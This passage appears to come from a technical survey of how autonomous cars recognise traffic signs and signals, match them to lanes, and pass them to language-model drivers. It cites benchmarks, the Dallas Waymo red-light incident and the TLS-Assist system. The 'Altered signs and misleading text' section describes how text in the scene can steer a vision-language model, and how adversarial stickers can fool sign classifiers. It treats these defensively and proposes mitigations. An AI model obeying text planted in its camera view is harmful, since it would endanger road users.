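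Cameras have to recognise signals and signs from far away. The stopping distance given earlier, 46 metres at 50 km/h, rises to 82 metres at 70 km/h, where the lamp is about eight pixels wide through the 8 mm lens. Text is even harder to recognise, because letters 10 cm tall are less than five pixels high at 50 metres, and even the crudest digital fonts use about seven.

Small signs are also common in research datasets. Lu and colleagues counted 26,361 labelled signs in TT100K, a Chinese collection of street images, and 37.8% of them were smaller than 32 × 32 pixels. Their system had a recall of 88.9% on this collection, so it missed or misread about one sign in nine.

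General-purpose models may lose even more detail, because many of them shrink the image before processing it. The version of LLaVA that Zhao and colleagues tested works on images of 336 × 336 pixels. If it received the whole camera image, a lamp at 50 metres would be two pixels wide. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by giving the model only the cropped sign, but this requires another component to find the sign first.

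### Specialists, image-text models and VLMs

Three kinds of model can identify what is in the box. One is a specialist classifier, which learns from labelled pictures of signs and assigns each sign a type from a fixed list.

CLIP is a contrastive image-text model. It turns an image into one list of numbers and a caption into another, and it is trained to make the two lists similar when the caption fits the image. To classify a sign, it compares the image with a caption for each type of sign, such as "a photo of a stop sign", and picks the closest match. An engineer can add a new type by writing a new caption.

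A VLM can also describe the sign or answer questions about it.

Zhao and colleagues compared all three on TS-1M, a collection of about 1.27 million pictures of signs that they assembled from public sources and sorted into 454 types. They trained every model on the same pictures and then tested it on others:

| Model | Kind | All signs | Rare types | Under 30 × 30 pixels | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
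| ResNet50 | specialist | 92.6% | 83.8% | 87.7% | 434 |
| ConvNeXt | specialist | 94.3% | 87.8% | 90.9% | 254 |
| CLIP | contrastive | 95.3% | 92.9% | 93.1% | 294 |
| LLaVA | VLM | 94.1% | 86.6% | 89.3% | 8 |

CLIP's lead is small overall but large on rare sign types (those with fewer than 40 test pictures). One explanation is that captions carry information that a few pictures can't, but Zhao and colleagues point out that the models also differ in design and earlier training data. All of these scores are for signs already cropped from the image, so they exclude signs that a detector would have missed.

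Without training on signs, the same models did very badly. CLIP named 6.6% of signs correctly and LLaVA 10.6%. LLaVA's score was low partly because its answer had to match the sign type's official name. CLIP chose from a list of those names, so this doesn't explain its low score.

*Mapillary Vistas Validation for Fine-Grained Traffic Signs* reports less favourable results for models that use text. It compared several VLMs with DINOv2, a vision model trained on images alone, using street scenes in which annotators had outlined each sign and split composite signs into their parts. DINOv2 beat every VLM on signs, vehicles and people. In TS-1M, by contrast, CLIP beat DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, by 95.3% to 91.9%. The tasks differ enough to explain this. In TS-1M, models name a cropped sign after training on a million examples, while in the Mapillary test they identify which parts of a whole scene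 belong to which kind of sign. Models trained to match images with captions probably learn what a picture is about better than they learn exactly where each thing is.

### Knowing the rule and reading the sign

When a VLM gets a traffic question wrong, it may not know the rule or it may have misread the sign. DriveQA, a benchmark Wei and colleagues built from American drivers' handbooks, tests knowledge of the rules and recognition of signs separately. GPT-4o answered 92% of the written questions correctly with access to handbook passages, and it identified about 94% of signs in simulated images.

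The second figure depends heavily on the choice of wrong answers. When Wei and colleagues drew them from the same category as the right one, so that a speed limit appeared among other speed limits, GPT-4o's score fell to 79%. It had evidently got some of the easier questions right by ruling out implausible options. A rule check provides no short list of options, and it often has to distinguish signs this similar. GPT-4o scored 85% on photographs of real streets.

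Training on simulated signs carries over only partly to real ones. After such training, a small VLM called Mini-InternVL recognised 91–97% of signs in the simulator, depending on the category, but only 69% in photographs of real signs, up from 57% before training. The hardest signs for the models included "no stopping", "no parking" and "weekday only", which look alike or depend on small text.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer VLMs do better on some of these tasks. *Beyond Scene Priors* (2026) tested several on multiple-choice questions whose answers depend on a small part of the image. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, read 96% of traffic signals correctly by day and 83% by night. The paper attributes many of the errors to a large background outweighing a few important pixels when the model combines the image with the question. Adding a component that strengthens the parts of the image most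 relevant to the question raised the scores to 99% by day and 87% by night.

Complicated signs remain difficult for models without special training. *SignReasoner* (2026) tested VLMs on signs that combine elements such as directions, lanes and notices. The best, InternVL3-78B, described 68% of them correctly, and a smaller model from the same family described 54% correctly.

None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, so they probably understate what a VLM can now read. Ramabadran and colleagues did test newer models, but their cone course did not involve reading signs. It did show that speed matters, because the car could keep moving while the models computed an answer, so a correct answer could come too late. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, CLIP classified 294 signs per second on one graphics card and LLaVA only 8. At a junction with ten signs and signals in view,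 LLaVA would need more than a second to name them all once. This is one reason to leave recognition to a specialist detector and give its results to a language model as text, as the TLS-Assist system does.

### Why a score of 99% can mislead

Specialist models have scored almost perfectly on some collections of signs. *SafeRoute* (2025) reports 99.8% for ResNet-50, the same design that scored 92.6% on TS-1M. The task a model has to perform varies a great deal between collections.

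Traffic-sign datasets differ in how finely they divide signs into types. *Squeeze-Aware-YOLO* (2026) tested a detector on three datasets. The Bangladeshi one has 15 specific types, but the Chinese one has only three broad classes (mandatory, prohibitory and warning), and the German one has four. A detector can therefore get a perfect score on the Chinese dataset without being able to tell "no entry" from "no overtaking". The labels differ so much that nobody can score a single model across all three datasets without changing the task.

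Rare signs barely affect overall accuracy. If a type makes up 0.1% of the test pictures, a model that misses every example of it loses only 0.1 percentage points. A model could therefore score 99.8% without ever recognising two such types. Lu and colleagues note that many studies drop types with fewer than 100 examples. Averaging the recall for each type is fairer because every type counts equally. In TS-1M, this lowers CLIP's result from 95.3% to 90.8%. For LLaVA on the smallest pictures, it lowers the result from 89.3% to 75.3%, which is a better guide to how LLaVA would handle an unusual sign in the distance.

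Test pictures can also be too similar to the training pictures. Zhao and colleagues kept each picture and its edited copies on the same side of the split, but two photographs of the same physical sign could still end up on opposite sides. To test the models on signs from new places, they retrained them without any pictures from a country's region and then tested them on that country. ResNet50 scored 95% on Belgian signs but 85% on Polish ones. CLIP scored between 94% and 98% in all nine countries. CLIP's result is encouraging, but it had already learned from a vast number of web images, which may well have included signs from those countries.

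Errors caused by night and glare are harder to fix. In *Beyond Scene Priors*, Qwen3-VL-4B made more than four times as many errors on signals at night as by day. After ordinary training on the benchmark's own questions, which included night scenes, it scored only 83% at night. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that every model did worse on very small pictures than on the full test. If the camera has not recorded the detail, better training can only help the model guess more accurately.

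*Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) covers 41 types of Indian sign at night, with glare, blur and rain. It keeps blurred or glaring images only if the sign is still visible. That is sensible for labelling, since a person has to know what the sign is, but it excludes the worst conditions, in which a car still has to obey the signs.

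### The dimmed light in Dallas

In May 2026, a Waymo robotaxi ran a red light at the junction of Irving Boulevard and Inwood Road in Dallas. Dashcam video in FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection* shows the car entering on red and driving through moving traffic. Other drivers avoided it, and nobody was hurt. A witness quoted in Dallas Express' *Waymo Self-Driving Car Red Light Violation Caught On Camera In Dallas* (2026) wrote that the car "kept creeping up" before it ran the light. Waymo's explanation was that the light was "heavily dimmed" from the turn lane.

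The two reports disagree about which turn lane was involved. FOX 4 reports that it was the right-turn lane, while Dallas Express reports that it was the "right-hand left-turn lane", presumably the right-hand one of two left-turn lanes. This affects which rule the car should have applied, because Texas usually allows a right turn on red after a stop but not a left turn across traffic.

Neither report includes the car's own record of what it detected. If Waymo's explanation is right, the dim lamp could have caused the violation in at least three ways:

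1. The lamp's confidence score fell below the threshold, and the detector reported no signal at all.
2. The detector found the signal, but the classifier labelled it as unlit.
3. The classifier reported the wrong colour.

The second possibility would fit the creeping. Texas drivers must treat a signal with no lamp lit as a stop sign, so a car that classified the signal as unlit would stop, edge forward and go when it detected a clear path. This is only a guess, and uncertainty from some other cause might also make a car creep.

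In all three cases, "always (red → not crossing)" would have passed vacuously in a monitor using the same perception module. An engineer can guard against this with the rule "at a junction with signals, always (not green → not crossing)", which requires positive evidence of a green light before the car crosses. If the lamp is dim or the module misses it, the car stays behind the line. The dangerous error is then a false green, so the threshold for green should be high.

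Under the stricter formula, the car needs a map or another source to establish that a junction has signals. Otherwise, if it misses the signal, it will treat the junction as an ordinary stretch of road. The car will also wait indefinitely at a dead signal, and the formula needs an exception for lawful right turns on red. A third value for the predicate, "unknown", would let the program distinguish an unlit lamp from one it cannot see well enough to judge. This distinction matters because the car may proceed with care at a dead signal but not at an unreadable one.

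Neel Bhatt, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told FOX 4 that systems trained on data will not work well in situations missing from that data. A faded lamp seen from one lane is easy to miss when collecting examples, but a fleet operator could find such cases systematically by looking for places where cars repeatedly fail to detect a signal that the map lists.

### Altered signs and misleading text

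Wear and accidents account for most damaged signs. *Rethinking Infrastructure Inspection as Image Difference Classification* (2026) collected 970 pairs of sign images from England's national road authority, each with an undamaged reference image and one from a later inspection. The defects include dirt, ageing and bent posts. The face of the sign was loose or detached in 184 cases, and someone had vandalised the sign in only 20.

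In 2018, however, Eykholt and colleagues showed that small, deliberate physical alterations to a stop sign made a classifier misread it in about 85% of the video frames from a moving car. They designed the alterations for that classifier, which was small by today's standards, so the figure does not transfer to current systems. But the result shows that tracking is a weak defence on its own, because if most frames are wrong in the same way, a majority vote across them gives the wrong answer with more confidence.

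VLMs are also vulnerable to text in the scene. They process it together with their instructions, so a sentence on a poster or the back of a lorry can influence the answer as if the engineer had written it. Even accurate and harmless text can disrupt recognition. Zhao and colleagues trained CLIP with the names of signs only, then added correct descriptions of the scene and the traffic rule to the captions at test time. CLIP's accuracy fell from about 95% to 67%, and LLaVA's fell from 94% to 84%. When the training had included the same descriptions, CLIP reached 96% and LLaVA 97%. The extra words were in the prompt and not in the scene, so the experiment does not measure how easily a sign can deceive a model. It does suggest that adding the text of a traffic rule to a prompt can reduce accuracy if the model is not retrained.

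Several design choices limit the damage. If the VLM may only fill in a fixed list of predicates, a misleading sentence can make one of them wrong but cannot directly control the car. The program can also ignore text outside the boxes drawn by a sign detector, which excludes posters and most advertisements. A map exposes the error when a stop sign is read as something else, but it cannot help with roadworks signs, which are too temporary to appear on most maps.

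An engineer can let unconfirmed text add a restriction but never lift one. A fake "end of speed limit" sign then has no effect unless a second source confirms it. Someone could still use a fake stop sign to block a road, but the car would at least be stationary.

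## Finding which signal or sign applies to the vehicle

A perception module can read every sign in view correctly and still give the rule check the wrong facts. *Driving by the Rules* (Chang, Xue et al., 2024) gives the example of a Chinese sign that reserves a lane for buses on workdays from 7:00 to 9:00 and from 17:00 to 19:00. The detector reports the same sign regardless of the time or the type of vehicle, although on a workday a car may drive in the lane at noon but not at 17:30, and a bus may drive in it at either time.

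The check needs a narrower predicate, that the rule binds this car, here and now. That predicate is true only if the rule covers:

- the lane the car is in or about to enter;
- the manoeuvre it plans;
- its type of vehicle;
- the current time and date;
- its position, between the point where the rule starts and the point where it ends.

If the program wrongly judges any of these conditions false, the rule is inactive and the car passes without being tested against it. If the program ignores one of the conditions, the rule is active too often. The car may then obey a speed limit meant for lorries, and a passenger will probably notice the error.

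### Projecting the map into the image

The most direct way to match a signal with a lane is to look it up in a map. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a dataset whose maps give each traffic light and sign a 3D position and orientation and link it to the lanes it governs. The positions are accurate enough to line up with the pixels in the recorded camera images.

A car with such a map works out its own position and heading, selects the signals linked to its lane, and calculates where each should appear in the image. It then takes the detection closest to that point as its signal. If the car has its heading slightly wrong, however, every calculated position moves sideways:

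*sideways shift* = *distance* × tan(*heading error*)

| Heading error | Shift at 30 m | Shift at 60 m | Shift at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 0.26 m | 0.52 m | 0.87 m |
| 1° | 0.52 m | 1.05 m | 1.75 m |
| 2° | 1.05 m | 2.10 m | 3.5 m |

If the signals hang over the middle of each lane, 3.5 metres apart, the program picks the neighbouring signal once the shift exceeds half that spacing, or 1.75 metres. An error of 0.5 degrees at 60 metres is harmless with this spacing, but would matter if two signals hung a metre apart. An error of 2 degrees at 100 metres puts the calculated position on the neighbouring signal. In the Californian junction, the program would then apply the green circle to the car in the left-turn lane. A camera knocked 2 degrees out of alignment has the same effect.

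The match improves as the car approaches, but it may improve too late. At 50 km/h, the car must identify the right signal by 46 metres from the line, where a 2-degree error shifts the signal by 1.6 metres, just under the limit. At 70 km/h, it must do so by 82 metres, where the same error shifts the signal by 2.9 metres, which is over the limit. A one-metre error in the car's sideways position, however, shifts the signal by one metre at any distance.

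An engineer can reduce the problem by matching all the signals at once. A heading error moves all the calculated positions in the same direction, so if the map lists four signals in a row and the detector finds four, the leftmost detection is almost certainly the leftmost signal on the map. This stops working when a lorry hides the signal at one end of the row. The three detections could then match either the first three or the last three signals on the map, and the heading error can determine which match is chosen.

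### Rules of thumb

Without a map, a program can guess which signal applies from the image alone. One simple rule is to obey the largest light in the image, assuming it is the nearest. Through the 8 mm lens described earlier, a lamp 50 metres away appears about half a pixel wider than one at 52 metres, so the choice among signals at one junction is more or less random.

Obeying the highest light in the image tends to pick the nearer of two successive junctions. If their signals hang 4 metres above the camera, a signal at 50 metres appears 186 pixels above the horizon and one at 80 metres only 116. The rule can't separate two lanes whose signals hang at the same height. A majority vote over detections, which TLS-Assist uses, also helps only after the program has excluded the lights for other lanes, because otherwise the green circles outvote the red arrow.

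Signs can also be matched to the wrong road. *Navigational Rule Derivation* (2016) describes an algorithm that works out how signs affect a road network. At each junction, an early version projected a cone of vision along every outgoing road and applied the signs inside the cone to that road. A sign that fell inside two cones produced a spurious rule for one of the roads. The final version collects all the signs near the junction before deciding which road each one belongs to.

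Chang and colleagues' simplest method matches characters on the sign and assigns the rule to the nearest lane. Even when given the correct rules, it found only 18% of the correct links between rules and lanes, and only 33% of the links it made were right. Nearness is a poor guide because the sign's wording often specifies the lane. One sign in their data reserves "the innermost lane" for buses, and that lane can be the furthest from a roadside sign.

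### Learning the link between signs and lanes

Researchers have therefore trained models to match signals and signs to the lanes they govern. OpenLane-V2, a 2023 benchmark, tests whether a model can find lanes, traffic lights and signs in camera images and match them correctly. It reuses about 2,000 clips from older driving datasets. *Reasoning to Regulate* (Luo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the benchmark mainly covers directional signs and labels each sign only with a category. A category is enough for "left turn only" but not for a bus lane that applies only at certain hours.

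Linking traffic lights to a lane may still leave more than one signal to choose from. A lane that allows both left turns and driving straight on can have a red arrow and a green circle at the same time. The program has to combine the link, the shape of the signal and the planned route to decide whether "the signal for my lane is red" is true.

Chang and colleagues built the MapDR dataset to cover the more detailed signs. It has over 10,000 video clips and more than 18,000 rules from Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, with each clip covering a 100 by 100 metre area around one sign. Annotators wrote each rule as a form with eight fields, including the type of lane, the vehicles allowed, the dates and hours, and the lowest and highest speeds, then linked the rule to the centre lines of the lanes it governs. A model has to fill in the form and make the links. A rule counts as correct only if every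 field is right.

The overall score is F1, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1. To raise it, a model has to get both the rule and its lane right:

| Method | How it receives the lanes | Precision on rules alone | F1 for rule and lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character matching, nearest lane | as map lines | 18% | 0.035 |
| Qwen-VL, a VLM | as coordinates in the prompt | 42% | 0.083 |
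| Qwen-VL | drawn on the image | 89% | 0.392 |
| RuleVLM (Qwen-VL with an added part) | through a network trained on map lines | 89% | 0.642 |
| VLE-MEE, two smaller models | through the same kind of network | 77% | 0.653 |
| Luo and colleagues | as in RuleVLM, with written reasoning | 88% | 0.723 |

Qwen-VL with the lanes drawn on the image reads signs as well as RuleVLM does, but its overall score is far lower. RuleVLM scores higher because it is given the shape of the road in a form it can use. The pair of small models reads signs less well but matched RuleVLM overall for the same reason. Better sign reading would therefore not have fixed most of Qwen-VL's errors.

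Luo and colleagues improved the link between signs and lanes by training the model to explain its choice before answering. To get explanations for training, they asked a larger VLM to choose the lanes, then revealed the right answer and asked for a corrected explanation. Even when given the answer, a model could contradict itself. One explanation placed a sign directly above a lane and, a few lines later, on a pole at the other side of the road. They kept an explanation only if a separate model could derive the right answer from it, which left 4,517 of 11,060.

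Training on these explanations alone lowered the score to 0.518, below RuleVLM's 0.642. Adding reinforcement learning raised it. In this step, the model writes eight answers to each question, and training favours the ones that score above the group's average. With reinforcement learning, the model scored 0.723 when trained on a mix of explanations and plain answers, and 0.671 when trained on plain answers only.

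At that score, about 28% of the rule-and-lane pairs the model proposes are wrong, even though its input includes the lane lines and identifies the sign to interpret. Its base model dates from 2023, so a newer one would probably do better. For now, this kind of model is better suited to cross-checking a map than to replacing one.

### Reading signs from the driver's position

A car doesn't need to understand every lane on the road. It needs its own lane and the ones it could move into next. Yang, Han and colleagues, in *SignEye*, a system published in November 2025, use this to simplify the problem. SignEye works in steps:

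1. Separate detectors find the signs, the lane lines and the roads.
2. A program labels the lanes "left", "current" and "right" as the driver would see them. It finds the current lane from the slope of the lane lines, which lean in opposite directions on either side of the car.
3. A VLM turns each sign into a sentence with a fixed pattern, such as "Current lane is truck lane, speed is limited from 80 to 100 km/h".
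4. The VLM assigns each sentence to a lane, or to all lanes.
5. It compares the result with the vehicle's type, size, weight and speed, and with the route, then picks its advice from a fixed list.

In one example, a car is travelling at 93 km/h in a lane that a sign reserves for lorries, with speed limits of 80–100 km/h. SignEye reports that the speed is within the limits but advises moving left into the lane for cars. A check of only the numbers on the sign would have missed that the car was in the wrong lane.

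Yang and colleagues collected 20,000 images from six Chinese provinces and municipalities and kept 2,000 for testing. SignEye chose the right advice 87.0% of the time, compared with 79.7% for the best general-purpose VLM tested. Many of the correct answers were "none", an answer that requires no knowledge of the car's lane. Excluding those cases, the scores were 85.6% and 75.9%.

The labels for left, current and right helped most where position mattered. When the correct answer was to change to the left lane, the labels raised accuracy from 53% to 83%. For a change to the right lane, accuracy rose from 46% to 68%, so SignEye still missed about a third of these cases.

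These figures probably overstate how well the system performs. Yang and colleagues automatically assigned each sign to the lane horizontally closest to it in the image, and built the advice from those assignments. A model can score well by reproducing that rule, even where the rule is wrong, as it would be for a roadside sign that applies to the innermost lane.

SignEye also takes 0.89 seconds to process each image. At 100 km/h the car travels 25 metres in that time. This delay is acceptable for a speed limit that applies for several kilometres, but not for a traffic light. When another vehicle hides most of a sign, SignEye may not detect it.

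### Limits that apply only at certain times

Many signs carry a supplementary plate, a smaller panel underneath that restricts the rule to certain vehicles, hours or distances. A pole can carry several signs, so the program has to match the plate to the right one and then check whether its condition is met. *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a benchmark for sign compliance, accounts for cases where one country may need a combination of signs and markings to express what another puts on a single sign.

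American school zones have a conditional speed limit, which may apply at posted hours on school days or while a beacon flashes. In outline, the constraint is "always ((in the zone and the zone is active) → speed at or below the school limit)". A camera can read the posted hours, but determining whether today is a school day requires the local school district's calendar. A flashing beacon, like the lamps on a school bus, takes several frames to recognise.

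On 9 October 2026, the US regulator NHTSA opened file DP26010 on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. It had received the petition on 23 September. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the file covers an estimated 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles of model year 2026 with the automated driving system engaged. It includes four reports, three of them social media posts that came with the petition, and no crashes or injuries.

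These are allegations, and NHTSA has not established that the cars broke the limits or identified a cause. The agency is reviewing the petition, a step before any formal investigation. According to Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026), it has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or reject the petition.

If the cars did speed, the fault could lie at almost any step. A car might miss the sign, misread the hours, use the wrong calendar, or fail to retain the limit after passing the sign. It might also have the correct limit and drive too fast anyway. Video filmed from outside doesn't show which of these happened, and each needs a different repair. In every case but the last, a monitor using the same information as the car would report no violation.

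An engineer can guard against some of these errors by treating a zone as active unless there is good evidence that it is not. Driving 300 metres at 20 mph instead of 35 mph adds only 14 seconds.

### Remembering a sign after passing it

A driver sees a speed limit sign for a few seconds and obeys it for kilometres. *Navigational Rule Derivation* therefore suggests adding a memory to its algorithm to mark each stretch of road with a speed limit along the way. A rule check needs a similar memory, because a monitor that uses only the current image has no speed limit to enforce between signs.

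For each sign, the program should store the rule, the lanes and vehicles it covers, where it starts and what ends it. A speed limit may end at a new limit, at an "end of limit" sign, after a distance given on a plate or, in some countries, at the next junction. The program also has to drop the limit when the car turns onto another road. If a car joins a road between two signs, it has not passed the sign that set the current limit, so the program needs a map to supply it.

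The program should store the sign's condition, such as its hours, as well as whether the rule currently applies. For example, a car might pass a bus-lane sign at 16:58, two minutes before the restriction starts. The car may still use the lane, so a program that discards inactive rules will not keep this one. If the car is still in the lane at 17:00, it is breaking the law, and the program can't detect this because the sign is no longer in view.

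*Persistent Autoregressive Mapping with Traffic Rules for Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PAMR, a model with this kind of memory. PAMR maps the lanes and their rules together, in 22.4-metre stretches of road that each overlap the next by 10%. It carries the lanes and rules near the edge of one stretch into the next, so a lane is still mapped as a bus lane after the sign has left the image.

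PAMR scored 70.4 out of 100 on a measure that requires the lane, the rule and the link between them to be right. RuleVLM scored 64.2 on the older task, in which the lanes are provided, so the two results are not strictly comparable. The clips are the same as in MapDR and stay close to a single sign. They test whether the model retains a rule for tens of metres, which is little evidence of whether it would retain a speed limit that lasts for ten kilometres.

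A vehicle should remember the state of a traffic light for a much shorter time. A car waiting at the line may be too close to its signal for the camera to detect it. The car can safely keep treating the light as red, but a green light detected two seconds ago may have changed.

### When something overrides the sign

Temporary signs can reverse a permanent rule. Yang and colleagues give the example of an emergency lane, normally closed to ordinary traffic, that the authorities open with a temporary sign during heavy congestion. Roadworks also often shift lanes sideways, so a sign that the map links to the middle lane may now stand over a different one. The program needs to rank temporary signs above permanent ones and restore the permanent rule where the works end. If it misses the sign marking the end of the works, the car will keep following the temporary rule.

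A police officer's directions override both signs and signals in most countries. The program has to recognise that the person is an officer, interpret the gesture and work out which lane it is for. This last step is the same problem of relevance, but with no map to help. If the car misses an officer's gesture to stop and drives through on green, the red-light check correctly passes, because the car has broken a different rule. An engineer can make the car stop for anyone who appears to be directing traffic, but require confirmation, perhaps from a remote operator, before it follows a gesture through a red light. This prevents a prankster from waving the car into a junction, though it may leave the car blocking a road that the officer is trying to clear.

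An outdated map is easiest to detect when a signal has moved, because the car finds nothing at the calculated position or finds a signal the map doesn't list. It is much harder to detect when only the lanes have changed. Suppose a city repaints a junction and turns a straight-ahead lane into a left-turn lane. The old map still links that lane to the green circle, and the car finds the circle where the map places it, so the map appears correct. Only the arrow painted on the road shows the mistake, so the program should check both the signals and the road markings against the map. If either disagrees with the map, the car should follow the more restrictive reading until it has better evidence.

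## Passing detections to a language model as text

After a program detects a red light and decides that it governs the car's lane, it has to pass that fact to whatever is steering. If a language model is steering, the simplest way is to write the fact into its prompt. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (Schmidt, Abdul Nazar and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, TLS-Assist. A separate detector finds lights and signs in the camera images, a program turns the detections into a sentence or two, and the driving model receives this text along with its usual images and directions. An engineer can add the detector to an existing system without retraining the driving model.

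Schmidt and colleagues tested TLS-Assist on two driving models. *LMDrive* (Shao, Hu and colleagues, 2023) trained a system built on a language model to drive in the CARLA simulator from cameras, lidar and written directions such as "turn left at the next junction". *BEVDriver* (Winter, Azer and Flohr, 2025) extends the same design with a richer top-down map of the surroundings. LMDrive already accepted short warnings, called notices, which might come from a passenger who has spotted a cyclist. TLS-Assist writes its sentences in the same form.

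### Seven steps from image to sentence

TLS-Assist has seven components:

1. *Image preprocessing* stitches the views of three front cameras into one panorama and crops it. If the stitching fails, it uses the centre camera alone.
2. *Traffic light detection* uses a YOLO network to label each light red, yellow, green or off.
3. *Relevance prediction* picks the colour that most of the detected lights show. If there is no clear majority, red beats yellow, yellow beats green and green beats off.
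4. *State validation* compares that colour with the two previous frames.
5. *Traffic sign detection* uses a second YOLO network to find stop signs, yield signs and speed limits of 30, 60 and 90.
6. *Sign prioritisation* drops duplicates and very small detections, then ranks the rest. Stop comes first, then yield, then the speed limits from lowest to highest.
7. *The message generator* looks up a fixed sentence for the light and another for the sign, and joins them.

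The sentence for a red light is "Red light ahead, stop the vehicle!" The two networks together take about 26 milliseconds per image, so the sentence arrives quickly enough to be useful.

The third step is the weakest. Suppose two straight lanes have green lights and a turn lane has a red one. Green wins the vote two to one, and a car in the turn lane receives an instruction to go. The rule that red overrides green does not help, because it applies only when there is no majority. A panorama can make this worse by including more lights meant for other traffic. Matching lights to lanes before the vote would avoid this error. A simpler precaution is to delete the green sentence, so that a wrong vote could suppress a warning but could not produce an instruction to go.

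The fixed sentences also lose information. The detector has no separate labels for arrows, so a red arrow and a red circle produce the same text. A signal that is switched off produces no text, so an empty message can mean that the junction has no signal, the signal is off, or the detector missed it. The sentence for a yield sign says to let oncoming traffic proceed, but a yield sign normally requires the car to give way to traffic on the road it is about to join. A better camera would not correct this error, because the rule itself was translated incorrectly.

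### Smoothing the colour over three frames

State validation is meant to stop the message from flickering when the detector misreads a single frame. It gives each possible state *c* a score:

*W*(*c*) = sum of (*N* − *k*) × *S*(*c*), over the frames *k* = 0, 1, …, *N* − 1 that show state *c*

Here *k* counts backwards from the current frame, so recent frames weigh more. *S* is a fixed importance of 3 for red, 2 for green, 1 for yellow and 0 for no detection. Schmidt and colleagues set *N* to 3, which weights the current frame by 3, the previous one by 2 and the one before that by 1. The state with the highest score goes into the message.

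| Last three frames, oldest first | Red | Green | Yellow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green, green, red | 9 | 6 | 0 | red |
| red, red, green | 9 | 6 | 0 | red |
| red, green, green | 3 | 10 | 0 | green |
| green, green, yellow | 0 | 6 | 3 | green |
| green, none, none | 0 | 2 | 0 | green |

A new red takes effect at once, while a new green must appear twice in a row. This is safer because a single false green cannot release a waiting car, though two in a row can.

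This score treats yellow the opposite way, ranking it below green even though the relevance step ranks it above. A light that has just changed from green to yellow therefore still counts as green for one more frame. If the two weights were swapped, yellow would outscore green 6 to 3 and be reported immediately. At ten frames per second, the delay is only a tenth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres, but it is hard to see why the two steps should rank the colours differently.

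Because "no detection" has a weight of zero, an earlier detection of green also persists through two frames in which the detector finds nothing. Smoothing cannot correct a majority vote that is wrong in the same way in every frame.

### What the messages changed

Schmidt and colleagues used LangAuto, a benchmark that Shao and colleagues built in CARLA, with routes in eight simulated towns. Its main measure is the driving score. For each route, this multiplies the percentage completed by an infraction score, which starts at 1 and shrinks with every collision or violation. The results are averages over short, medium and long routes, with three runs of each:

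| System | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score | Red-light infractions | Stop-sign infractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 40.38 | 52.77% | 0.79 | 5.86 | 0.37 |
| with light messages | 46.08 | 56.64% | 0.82 | 5.11 | 0.36 |
| with sign messages | 43.38 | 54.90% | 0.80 | 5.78 | 0.07 |
| with both | 42.57 | 54.62% | 0.80 | 4.22 | 0.07 |
| BEVDriver | 44.70 | 49.70% | 0.90 | 3.74 | 0.74 |
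| with light messages | 48.69 | 55.31% | 0.88 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| with sign messages | 46.39 | 53.56% | 0.87 | 3.46 | 0.53 |
| with both | 48.12 | 57.12% | 0.86 | 1.65 | 0.49 |

The last two columns give the clearest evidence that the models use the text. Messages about traffic lights reduced red-light infractions but barely changed stop-sign infractions, while messages about signs mostly showed the opposite pattern. If any extra sentence simply made the models more cautious, either type of message should have reduced both kinds of infraction.

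The text helped some models more than others. The same light module cut red-light infractions by 64% in BEVDriver but by only 13% in LMDrive.

LMDrive did worse with both modules than with light messages alone. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the two sentences may be redundant or conflicting, which makes it harder for the language model to pick out the important one. This can't fully explain the drop, because LMDrive ran the fewest red lights when it had both. It lost points elsewhere, partly by straying from its route more often. Another possible explanation is that LMDrive had never trained on two notices at once, because Shao and colleagues removed the notices from 75% of their training clips and kept at most one in each of the others. Their notices also covered lights but not stop signs or speed limits. The unfamiliar stop-sign sentence still seems to have worked, since stop-sign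 infractions fell by 81%.

BEVDriver's infraction score got slightly worse with traffic-light messages, from 0.90 to 0.88, even though it ran far fewer red lights. Schmidt and colleagues attribute this to the car completing more of each route, which gave it more chances to commit infractions. It drove about 11% farther, which would have lowered the score to roughly 0.89 if the rate of infractions had stayed the same. But the rate should have improved, because red-light and stop-sign infractions, route deviations and timeouts all fell, so something else, probably collisions, must have become more common.

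These driving scores are also noisy. In Shao and colleagues' tests of their best version of LMDrive, scores varied by about two to four points between runs on the same set of routes. If scores vary as much here, LMDrive's gain of 5.7 points from light messages is probably real, but its gain of 2.2 points with both modules could be chance. The scores also depend on the graphics card, so Schmidt and colleagues reran both models without TLS-Assist on their own equipment. BEVDriver scored 42.22 on medium-length routes, compared with the 66.7 that Winter and colleagues had reported, so only scores within the table can be safely compared.

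Rewording the directions without adding information can change the driving score just as much. In *ICR-Drive*, Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026) replayed identical routes with the same two models and varied the wording of the directions. Paraphrasing lowered LMDrive's score by 14.94 points on the shortest routes and raised it by 5.11 on the longest. Typing errors and odd capitals raised it by 9.44 on the longest routes. A fair test of TLS-Assist would therefore include a control run with an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

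Filtering the detections helped LMDrive more than adding the detector did. Without the majority vote and the smoothing, light messages raised its driving score only to 42.46.

### Image features, sentences and object lists

Both driving models could in principle work without the messages, because they already receive the traffic lights as visual tokens, the lists of numbers that represent an image inside a language model. LMDrive's vision system produces 406 tokens per frame: 400 for a top-down map, five for the path ahead and one for the traffic light. Another network then condenses all 406 to four before they reach the language model, so the light's colour may sometimes be lost.

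Visual tokens are also hard to check. While training the vision system, Shao and colleagues attached a small classifier that predicted the traffic light's colour from its token, but they discarded it after that stage. Winter and colleagues likewise drop BEVDriver's traffic-light output when the car drives. An engineer investigating a violation then has no record of the colour the model was acting on. A sentence in the prompt records that colour, and a rule check can use the same record. However, visual tokens can carry details that no template covers, such as the position of a signal or a lorry partly hiding it.

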